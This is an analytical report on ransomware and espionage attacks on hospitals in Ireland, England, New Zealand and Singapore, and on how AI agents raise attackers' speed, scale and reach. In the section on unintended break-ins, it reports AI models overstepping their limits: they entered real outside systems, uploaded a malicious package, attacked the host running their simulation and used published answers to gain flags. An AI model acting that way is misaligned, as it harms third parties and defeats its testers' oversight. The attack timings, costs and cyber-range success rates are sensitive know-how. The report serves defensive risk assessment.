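It is harder to say what kept the attack in Ireland from spreading automatically. The attackers broke into one or two hospitals a day, and self-spreading software might have reached many more before anyone reacted. PwC gives EternalBlue, the exploit (a way of using a software flaw to break in) behind WannaCry, as an example of how the attack could have spread. EternalBlue had been public for four years, so the attackers could easily have obtained it. They may have preferred to control the timing because they wanted to steal data first. EternalBlue might also have failed on machines with the 2017 patch. PwC found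 patching ineffective across the network but did not say how many machines lacked that patch.

At Waikato, the consultancy McGrathNicol thought the board might have limited the damage by acting to stop the ransomware spreading. InPhySec replied that the attack had plainly succeeded, "at least in part". It also described a single release of ransomware that went no further. That could mean either that the defence was quick or that the attackers had already done all they planned. The attackers' movements are redacted in the published review, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The backups are a clearer case of defence limiting the damage, because somewhat better attackers would probably have failed to reach them too.

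The two lists therefore support a narrower conclusion than PwC's phrase "relative simplicity" implies. The attackers set some of the limits, but more clearly through their intent than their skill. PwC's best argument about skill is that more sophisticated attackers might have gathered intelligence first and exploited it subtly. For example, they could have learned which systems doctors most depended on, though the HSE itself had no list of these systems.

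### WannaCry and its borrowed exploit

WannaCry is better evidence about skill, because its makers built it around an exploit that few people could have developed. The US National Security Agency had created the exploit, EternalBlue, which leaked online in April 2017. The following month somebody released the ransomware, which used EternalBlue to copy itself between Windows computers without anyone opening an attachment. The American and British governments later blamed hackers linked to North Korea, so the people responsible were probably not beginners, but they did not have to develop the exploit, which was the hardest part.

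*Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) cites a Europol estimate that WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. The victims included Renault, FedEx and Russia's interior ministry. William Smart was chief information officer for England's health and social care system, so he was close to the organisations he reviewed, although the report is labelled independent.

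Once the exploit was packaged in this way, the people using it no longer needed the skill to develop it. They also no longer needed staff to break into each victim, because every infected computer could look for others to infect. WannaCry infected 595 of England's 7,454 GP practices, as well as the 34 hospital trusts, without anyone choosing them as targets.

Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry infected, 23 had more staff than the median trust. The National Audit Office had limited evidence on why larger trusts were infected more often, but WannaCry exploited a part of Windows used for sharing files, so a big Windows network gave it more computers to reach. Some trusts also said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to manage.

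NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500, including follow-up appointments it had not counted. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled.

The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* page records that Amyas Morse called the WannaCry attack unsophisticated and warned of more sophisticated threats. His description fits the way WannaCry was used but not the exploit inside it. Hospitals had to defend themselves against an exploit that took very scarce skill to develop, even though the attackers used it fairly crudely.

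### Why the patch was missing

Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, two months before the outbreak. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts on 17 March and again in late April to install it. The National Audit Office dates the second alert to 28 April, but Smart dates it to 25 April, the day after the telecoms company BT passed on intelligence about a specific threat.

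Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, and installing the patch would have protected them. Better-managed firewalls would have protected even organisations that had not installed the patch. Only a minority of infected devices ran Windows XP, though it got much of the blame at the time.

Smart writes that none of the 80 affected NHS organisations had applied the patch, but the evidence in his footnote covers only the infected ones. NHS Digital had told the National Audit Office that all of these had unpatched or unsupported systems. Another 46 of the 80 affected trusts were not classed as infected. They had reported other disruption, often because they shut down systems as a precaution, and some of them may have installed the patch.

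Missing patches did not always lead to infection either. By the Sunday evening after the outbreak, fewer than half of GP practices had applied the necessary patches, yet WannaCry had infected only 8% of all practices. Firewalls may have protected some of the unpatched practices, and others may have been lucky.

Several organisations shared responsibility for the failure to patch. NHS Digital could advise trusts but not give them orders, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had followed the advice. Manufacturers controlled the software in many scanners. InPhySec adds that hospitals worry that an update could destabilise a system that patients' lives depend on. These are reasons to delay patching particular machines, but they don't explain why so many ordinary Windows 7 computers went unpatched for two months.

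WannaCry's success in the NHS was therefore organisation-limited, since the NHS had the means to stop it and the attack didn't require more skilled attackers. Before 14 March, however, the same exploit would have worked on any fully updated Windows 7 computer that it could reach. Patching protects against publicly known flaws, but much less against an attacker who finds a new one first.

Patching also does little against a stolen password. Waikato's patching was up to date, and its systems still went down. A hospital that responded to WannaCry only by patching faster would have protected itself from that kind of attack but not from most of the break-ins in the previous sections.

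### The kill switch

WannaCry's makers left a weakness in their software. Before locking a computer, it tried to contact a particular web domain. A researcher activated this kill switch by registering the domain, after which WannaCry did not lock newly infected computers that could reach it.

The NHS later identified 21 more trusts whose systems had tried to contact the domain but had not been locked out. Some may have been infected after the researcher acted, and others may have contacted it as part of their own security work. If all 21 were infected, the kill switch prevented them from being locked out like the other 34. It presumably also protected trusts that WannaCry would have reached later.

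By the definition used here, the harm was partly skill-limited, because the same trusts, with the same missing patch, would have suffered more from a version without the kill switch. The makers could have produced that version with the state-grade exploit they already had, just by taking more care with the rest of the software.

WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the NHS "was lucky" because the kill switch was found quickly and the attack came on "a Friday afternoon in the summer". The first trusts actually reported problems late on a Friday morning in May, but the day did help. Most GP practices close at weekends, so technicians had two days to repair computers before patients returned. Hospitals benefit less from a weekend, because emergency patients keep arriving while fewer technicians are on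 duty.

Because every victim faced the same software, one researcher could protect organisations around the world with a single action. Nobody could have done that in Ireland, where people were directing the attack and could change methods when one failed.

### Espionage in Singapore

The attackers who broke into SingHealth in 2017 and 2018 wanted information, above all about the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, whose records they looked up repeatedly. They copied the details of 1.5 million patients and, for about 159,000 of them, also took records of dispensed medicines.

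The Committee of Inquiry found that the attackers were skilled and well resourced. Its executive summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), describes stealthy, custom-made malware and several hidden ways back into the network. MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a ministerial statement to parliament, adds that attackers of this type are usually linked to a state. The minister said the government knew who was responsible but would not name them, citing national security.

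Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution, and a health service has an obvious interest in describing its attackers as highly skilled. But foreign experts supported the committee's finding about the attackers' skill, and the committee also criticized the staff severely, so the finding doesn't read like an attempt to excuse them.

The attackers first got in around 23 August 2017, probably through phishing, and then did little for several months. From December they spread through the network and took over administrator accounts. From May 2018 they tried repeatedly to open the patient database and failed. On 26 June they obtained a login for it, probably through a flaw in the records software, and the next day they began copying data. A case study by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says they took a full year to get this far, but by the inquiry's dates it was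 about ten months.

A less capable group would probably have got stuck at the database, or given up and looked for an easier victim. Whether this attack succeeded depended on the attackers' skill and persistence, more clearly than in any of the ransomware cases. Even better attackers might have found the flaw in May and finished before anyone noticed them.

Administrators at IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's computer systems, noticed unauthorised logins and failed attempts to open the database on 11 June, 16 days before the theft began. They saw more such activity on 12, 13 and 26 June. But the manager responsible for responding to incidents delayed reporting it because he expected extra pressure on his team once senior management knew. SingHealth's information security officer did not understand what he had been told and let that manager decide whether to report it. The committee also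 found signs that staff feared a false alarm would reflect badly on them. IHiS's senior management heard about the intrusion on 9 July, five days after the theft had ended.

Some of the technical weaknesses had been known since early 2017, when a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) found weak administrator passwords and poor separation around important servers. IHiS mismanaged the repairs. It had also added a second login check for administrators on the servers that led to the database, but had left other ways in that did not require it.

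The committee concluded that the theft "was not inevitable" and that the attackers were "stealthy but not silent". The best evidence for this is that ordinary IT staff stopped a highly skilled group at the last stage of the attack. On 4 July an administrator noticed strange requests to the database and worked with colleagues to block them, and the attackers never made another successful one. The staff had no help from the national cybersecurity agency, which heard about the attack only on 10 July.

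If staff had raised the alarm on 11 June, they would probably have prevented that summer's theft, but the attackers might have come back by another route. Investigators found more malicious activity on 19 July, and it ended only after SingHealth separated its computers from the internet the next day. A group that wants one particular patient's records can't move on to a different hospital, as an affiliate looking for a ransom can.

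Singapore's privacy regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000. Healthcare IT News' *IHiS and SingHealth fined S$1 million in total by PDPC* reports that the regulator also recognised both organisations as victims of a skilled attacker. These judgements are consistent because the organisations could have made the theft harder and noticed it sooner, even if they could not have kept this group out permanently.

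The attackers' aims also limited the harm. They held administrator accounts that controlled whole domains, the kind of access a gang used to shut down Ireland's national health service. They could probably have encrypted much of SingHealth's network as well, but they were interested only in reading the records.

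## What AI now adds to a cyberattack

The group that broke into SingHealth had rare skills and worked patiently for about ten months. An ordinary ransomware affiliate usually has neither the skill nor the patience, but AI could in principle make up for some of that lack. AI uplift is the increase in attackers' success, speed, number of attacks or resulting harm that comes from using AI. There are three kinds of public evidence about it. Security firms and governments have described criminals using AI, researchers have tested AI models by having them attack simulated networks, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several real systems that nobody meant them to attack. An AI agent is a model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step, often for hours.

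### Criminals with AI agents

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little. But it also said that they exploited no new weaknesses and could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

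A marked rise from an unknown starting point could still mean few attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported three weeks earlier that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the flood of newly discovered software flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers who would have struck anyway are switching to AI tools. If AI-assisted attacks began to rise only in September, they can explain little of the record number of ransomware claims from July to September 2026.

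An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware operation accidentally left a server open to the internet, where researchers from the security firm CloudSEK found it. The server held data stolen from organisations on several continents and notes in Russian for an AI agent, according to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026). The agent did reconnaissance, worked on the attack tools and kept records so that a new session could resume where the last one had stopped. The human chose the targets and approved sensitive steps, and one rule barred the agent from testing stolen passwords without permission.

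Most of this affiliate's attempts failed. It searched hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw, without a confirmed break-in. Its successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched program, much like the entry routes in the hospital cases. CloudSEK had earlier found that an affiliate of The Gentlemen was also working through an AI assistant.

A British school attack in September 2026 shows a similar division of work. The attackers encrypted 37 machines and stole financial data (Ofonagoro, 2026, *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*; Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*). The security firm Bitdefender investigated, and *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) called the attack the firm's first case of a "hybrid operation", with a person at the keyboard for some parts and an AI agent apparently handling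 others. Ofonagoro more cautiously reported signs of possible AI use, which is sensible because investigators who see only the victim's systems have to infer whether a person or an agent entered a command.

*Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack* (Velasco, 2026) covered in July a campaign driven by a language model, which another security firm, Sysdig, had found. Security firms gain attention by announcing a first, and who chose the victim and who negotiated the ransom matter more than labels like "fully agentic".

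Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described an earlier campaign, the best known with health organisations among its victims. A criminal used Anthropic's Claude model as an agent against at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, with demands of up to about half a million dollars, but did not encrypt anything. The criminal still directed the campaign, but AI did more of the extortion than in the Rhysida case. It analysed the stolen data to help set the demands and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the regulations each victim had to follow.

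Unlike the hospital reviewers, Anthropic could see what its model had done. But it sees misuse only of its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. None of these accounts shows how the same criminals would have done without AI. The Rhysida affiliate might have used the same leaked passwords by hand, perhaps against fewer victims.

No hospital attack with documented AI use appears to have a full public review. That is only weak evidence that AI has played no part in such attacks. CloudSEK learned about the Rhysida affiliate's agent only because of an open server. Reviews also appear slowly. Ontario's privacy commissioner published a decision in 2025 about a 2023 attack. At that pace, reviews of attacks from autumn 2026 would appear in 2028.

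### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers can test attacks and defences safely. They can repeat an attack with a different AI model, which reviewers of a real incident cannot do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), published in April, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In June, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results all year, most recently in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

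In the table, a flag is a marker placed on a machine for the attacker to collect.

| Tested by | Attacking model | Network | Result | Defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight networks of up to 30 machines, one hour each | 67 of 164 flags (41%) | Nobody |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Technology company, about 20 machines | Full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found | Nobody |
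| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Health-care provider and government agency, about 15 machines | Control of both, over five sessions | Nobody |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | "The Last Ones", a small company network | 6 of 10 attempts | Nobody |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 attempts | Nobody |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | "Cooling Tower", a second small network | 3 of 10 attempts | Nobody |
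| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Eight company-style networks, 156 machines in all | 31.7% of tasks, or 46.3% with detailed hints | Antivirus, decoys or a simulated defender on some networks |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | "Zero Energy", a hardened company network | Every completed run | Automatic protection, but no staff |

These results can't be ranked by percentage, because a flag, a machine and a whole network are different units. The 41% is also an average over very different networks. Claude Opus 4.6 captured every flag on the four small and medium-sized networks but made only partial progress on the larger ones.

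Of these tests, the scenario with a health-care provider came closest to a hospital. The provider and the agency had separate firewalls and login systems. Claude Opus 4.6 needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over both. In its best single session, which lasted about 11 hours, it took over the provider but not the agency. It made the most progress by cracking an administrator password that several machines shared, which gave it access to six more of them. The scenario modelled mail servers, workstations and login systems, but did not measure effects on care.

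On the technology company's network, the agent took just over four hours and exploited no software flaws. Every step relied on default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. Like the break-ins at Advanced and Change Healthcare, the attack depended on weaknesses in the organisation's own security. The researchers gave the agent one message to start each session and sometimes told it to continue, but offered no tactical advice. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops AI security tools, and others work for the firm that supplied the two most realistic networks, so independent replication would be useful. When they added AI defenders, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario.

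Liu and colleagues found more limits. GPT-5.5 did best on the internal networks, while the other five systems averaged between 6% and 15%. Agents wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit. In one case, they broke into an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. They also set off decoys and left warnings that a real security team might have noticed. But when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents altered it and regained access.

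Each task had a two-hour limit, so an attacker with more time might have done better. The tests also left out phishing and attacks on Windows domains. The attack on Ireland's HSE involved both, so these success rates are a poor guide to how well an agent could repeat it.

AISI's Zero Energy result is stronger. The institute built the range with the security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive research. The network separated office work, administration and research, protected internal traffic, and had no deliberate way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

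Zero Energy directly applies the attacker's half of the counterfactual test, because the network stayed the same while the attacker went from always failing to always succeeding. For GPT-5.6 Sol, skill limited the outcome.

The result still doesn't predict how often such an attack would succeed outside the laboratory. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models helping with attacks. One Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. The simulation had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. AISI tested the models on their own, so it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

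These conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. A hospital's old scanners and forgotten accounts would probably help an attacker, while an alert security team would get in the way. But the lack of a security team in the tests may matter less for hospitals that are slow to act on alerts. The HSE, for example, left alerts on its servers unresolved for most of a week.

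The pace of AI progress is easier to establish than the danger to any one network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The target network was weakly defended, and AISI noted that its ranges then had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. By December two models could beat a hardened network. In response, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of such models changes the risk for every organisation.

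### Break-ins that nobody intended

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed logins (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

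AISI also had an incident during range testing, and described the model's behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" while it was still investigating. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw a milder version in their laboratory. Agents that could make no progress against their targets began attacking the system that ran the simulation, and the researchers had to explicitly forbid this. One agent also looked up published solutions, and the team discarded the five flags it gained that way.

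In the incident closest to health care, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

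These cases are better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the systems were real and their owners had not prepared them for a test. They show that an agent can enter a real organisation without a criminal choosing it as a target. They are weak evidence of how often a deliberate attack would succeed, because nobody has published how many systems agents tried and failed to enter. A data portal is also much smaller than a hospital network, and an agent can breach one without spreading, finding the backups or encrypting anything.

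### Which limits AI has loosened

The best-supported benefit to attackers is saved labour. The Rhysida affiliate gave routine work to an agent but still made the decisions, and the 2025 extortionist ran a campaign that once might have needed a team. The AI is also cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, while the average ransom demand in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 3,500 times as much. The $168 excludes the attacker's time, failed attempts on other targets, and the work of stealing data and collecting a ransom, but even a much higher cost would be small compared with a single ransom payment.

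Because AI saves labour, each attacker should be able to try more targets, though the evidence for this is thinner. Criminals could scan the whole internet for a known flaw long before AI agents existed, as the Rhysida affiliate's fruitless search might suggest. Agents can now follow up many leads at once, each of which used to need a person. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed in an isolated network that AI-driven software can spread itself between computers and adapt to each one. But no public count yet separates extra attacks due to AI from those that would have happened anyway.

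The gain in speed depends on the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours to gain administrator control of Zero Energy. The people who attacked Advanced in 2022 controlled a domain after about five and a half hours, but they started with a valid login and faced much weaker defences. Claude Opus 4.6 took about four hours to compromise most of a network full of default passwords, which is no faster than a good human team might manage. But the attackers in Ireland and Newfoundland paused for long periods between the steps of their attacks. An agent doesn't need to sleep or deal with other victims first, so it may save more time by shortening those pauses than by completing each step faster.

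It is much less clear how far AI turns novices into capable attackers. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware packages for up to about €1,100 and seemed to rely heavily on AI to write the code. Criminals could already rent ransomware, so AI may have made more difference to the seller than to the customers. The range tests suggest a larger effect, because an agent that works almost alone requires little skill from the person who starts it. But a novice would first need a capable model that wouldn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of the trials by Liu and colleagues, while the Zero Energy models had no such safeguards.

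Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a way round refusals because their developers cannot cut off a user. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that the best of them were four to five months behind the leading closed models on a set of 70 cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, the model that took over the simulated health-care provider, but results on separate tasks do not show that it could match Opus 4.6 over a long attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's testing centre, found in July that Kimi K3, then about to become open-weight, was well below the leaders at attacking The Last Ones. AISI also warned that the gap on its tasks does not predict whether open models will repeat the more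 recent jumps. If the gap holds, criminals could have something like the Zero Energy attackers, without safeguards, during the first half of 2027.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If so, some of the restraint seen in Ireland would remain.

The largest gap between tests and observed crime is in finding unknown flaws. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw, not planted by the researchers, in a popular application. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any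 in the top tier. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are rough. Some challenges could also be solved with a known flaw.

Software makers are seeing the effects of AI. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that some were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, as Martin reported. Yet the agency found that the AI-assisted attacks it had observed exploited no new weaknesses, perhaps because criminals can still get in through leaked passwords and missing patches.

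## Which hospital failures AI would make worse

The hospital failures that AI would probably worsen most are slow responses to alerts, slow patching and dependence on suppliers. Criminals can already get into weak hospitals through leaked passwords and missing patches, so AI would generally add little to the chance that a single attack on one succeeds. But it can also change how many hospitals criminals attack, how fast each attack runs and how much harm it does.

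### The argument that AI changes little

The argument is that AI adds little to the risk because hospitals fall to simple attacks, so attackers would gain little from the extra skill AI gives them.

The reviews support the claim that hospitals fall to simple attacks. In Ireland an employee opened an attachment, and elsewhere attackers logged in with someone else's password. But the reviews mostly cover organisations that fell, so they don't show how many hospitals would repel a simple attack. Ireland's Department of Health and Hospital A repelled one, and the public knows about it mainly because the same attackers shut down the HSE that week.

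The next step in the argument, that better attackers would gain little, holds only for hospitals where most attacks already succeed. A probability can't exceed 1, so if attackers succeed with probability *p*, more skill can multiply their successes by at most 1/*p*. That limit is 1.37 for the weak hospital in the earlier worked example, where *p* was 0.73, and 10 for a hospital that repels nine attacks in ten. The argument therefore gets weaker as hospitals improve.

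The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because the chance of success is only one part of the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

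Speed has no term of its own, but it affects both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI gives attackers perfect skill against the weak hospital, which raises their chance of success by 37%. Suppose it also doubles the number of attempts and raises the harm from each success by 20%. Expected harm then rises about 3.3-fold (1.37 × 2 × 1.2). Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By this measure, the extra attempts account for about 58% of the rise, the better chance of success for 26% and the greater harm for 15%. Someone who looked only at the chance of success would therefore miss most of the increase.

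The researchers applied this method to nine kinds of attack. Nine security experts gave estimates for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts who gave estimates for all nine kinds. No single factor drove the increase in every case. In the ransomware estimates, AI raised the number of successful attacks substantially for smaller firms but only modestly for large ones. The simulated experts put the total risk to large firms lower with the AI of 2025 than without it, because they expected clumsy tools to hinder attackers. The researchers think part of this drop came from how uncertainty was expressed in the language model's estimates.

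The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Because the two groups disagreed so much, the team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The study also defined "current" AI as that of October 2025, well before any model could take over a hardened test network. It is more useful for distinguishing the four factors than for estimating their size.

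### Whether criminals could use more break-ins

The argument that AI changes little looks much weaker if AI helps criminals attack more hospitals. A good counterargument is that a gang also has to negotiate with victims, collect and launder the money, and avoid arrest. If that work already takes up all its capacity, more break-ins won't earn it more money.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) support this view in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They argue that dull work such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers is a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, especially when police and internet companies make it harder. They found little evidence that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled criminals used it for routine coding, while beginners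 got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI.

Fraudsters show a similar pattern. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments on Dread, a dark-web forum. It sorts nine of the forum's communities into six stages of fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities that share knowledge but had barely reached those focused on carrying out fraud and laundering money. Fraud differs from ransomware, though, and people may use AI for laundering without discussing it on a forum.

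Extra attacks also seem to bring in less money. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025, but only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of the firm's clients that paid hit another record low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15% paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything.

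All this makes a large increase in attacks less likely, but it protects hospitals less than other targets. A hospital loses its systems before any negotiation starts. A gang with time to negotiate ten ransoms could encrypt fifty hospitals and pursue the ten most promising, and the other forty would still be diverting ambulances. Ireland refused to pay a ransom, and the HSE still spent four months recovering.

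Low payment rates could also lead some criminals to give up and others to attack more victims to earn the same amount, particularly if an AI agent does much of the work. If 28% of victims pay, a gang needs between three and four victims for each payment, and at 15% it needs almost seven.

AI would ease some of these limits more than others. Negotiation is mostly reading and writing, and the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case already used a model to help set demands and write ransom notes. Hughes and colleagues also thought criminals might successfully adopt AI for administration. Laundering probably did not hold back the extra attacks in 2025, because total payments hardly changed and gangs had little more to launder.

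Fear of arrest is harder for AI to remove, because police can still arrest the person running the agent and more attacks leave more evidence. In the estimates by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver of the increase. The experts, simulated by a language model, attributed this to the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. These reasons are plausible, but they didn't come from criminals.

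Attacks have also become much more common despite these limits. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 2,122 victims on the gangs' leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, up from 977 in the same quarter of 2024. These are the criminals' own claims, but such a large rise suggests that policing and the difficulty of laundering ransoms had not capped the number of attacks. The increase also came before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026.

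The forum studies are too early to cover that rise. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups and state hackers, which may include some of the crews that attack hospitals. AI will probably increase the number of attacks, but by less than the number of extra break-ins it makes possible. Even a moderate increase would matter to weak hospitals, because most attacks on them succeed.

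### A one-day attack on Ireland

A faster attacker shortens the defenders' response window without having to hide any better.

In Ireland, usable warnings reached people at four organisations between 10 and 13 May 2021, and the ransomware ran at about 01:00 on 14 May. Suppose the attackers had instead encrypted each organisation's systems one day after first breaking in. For the HSE, counting from when they first reached its servers on 7 May, that would have been 8 May.

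| | Actual time from warning to encryption | When a real response began | Likely result of a one-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | At least 25 hours after Hospital A's message | After encryption | Encrypted, as before |
| Hospital C | About 80 hours | After encryption | Encrypted, as before |
| Hospital A | One to two days | The day after entry | Uncertain |
| Department of Health | At most 25 hours | Two days after entry | Probably encrypted |

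The HSE would have lost its systems on 8 May. Its security supplier first emailed about the alerts on 12 May, and Hospital A made contact late that evening, so both warnings would have come four days after the damage. Only the HSE's own antivirus alerts could have prompted someone to act in time, but 8 May was a Saturday and, according to PwC, nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock.

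Hospital C asked its supplier about the suspicious activity at 17:06 on 10 May, the day the attackers got in. It received bad advice and did not investigate. It still had more than three days to ask someone else. If the attack had taken one day, it would have had only a night and perhaps part of the next day.

The Department of Health would have fared much worse in a one-day attack. The attackers entered its network on 11 May, but its monitoring company didn't raise the alarm until the 13th. A faster attack would have encrypted its systems on the 12th, before anyone there knew about the intruders or the department had the software that saved it.

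Hospital A is the hardest to judge. Its antivirus software deleted malware on 11 May, the day the attackers got in, and the hospital called in responders on the 12th. In a one-day attack, the ransomware would also have run on the 12th. The hospital might still have escaped if the responders had arrived early enough, or if deleting the malware had slowed the attackers down, but PwC gives no times for either.

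Two of the four organisations stopped the ransomware or blocked most of it. At the faster pace, at most one of them would have done so, and perhaps neither. The HSE and Hospital C were encrypted anyway, so the extra speed would have hurt only the two organisations that defended themselves well. People who claim that hospitals are too weak for better attackers to matter overlook defenders like these.

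The comparison assumes that the attackers could have done the same work in a day. They took control of 180 HSE systems and got into seven hospitals. If they had rushed, they might have reached fewer machines and stolen less data. They might also have set off more alerts at once, which would have been harder to overlook.

The people who attacked Advanced in 2022 needed 29 hours to get from login to encryption, so an attack this fast doesn't require AI. But AI could make such fast attacks easier and more common. The best model in the British government's tests typically took over a hardened network in less than a day, although it didn't have to steal data or encrypt anything.

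A hospital can still act within a day if it is willing to disconnect everything, as the HSE did once encryption had made the attack unmistakable. Faster attackers would force more hospitals to decide whether to disconnect after only a few alerts, and those that disconnected over a false alarm would cancel appointments and operations unnecessarily.

### The seven failures compared

The table shows how AI would probably affect each of the main failures described in the reviews. The last column rates the evidence for AI's effect, not for the failure itself.

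| Failure | What limited the attacks | Likely effect of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing login checks | The organisation's security, and the supply of stolen passwords | More attempts, with little change in the success of each | Moderate |
| Unpatched systems | The organisation for old flaws, attackers' skill for new ones | Less time to patch | Strong for finding flaws, weak for use by criminals |
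| Ignored alerts | The organisation's response | Little where nobody responds, large where staff respond within days | Moderate, from the Irish dates and simulations |
| Flat networks | The organisation's barriers, and attackers' labour | Faster spread to more sites | Moderate, from simulations |
| Reachable backups | The organisation's storage, and perhaps attackers' skill | More attackers find them | Weak |
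| Untested recovery plans | The organisation's preparation | Mostly indirect, through more attacks at once | Inference only |
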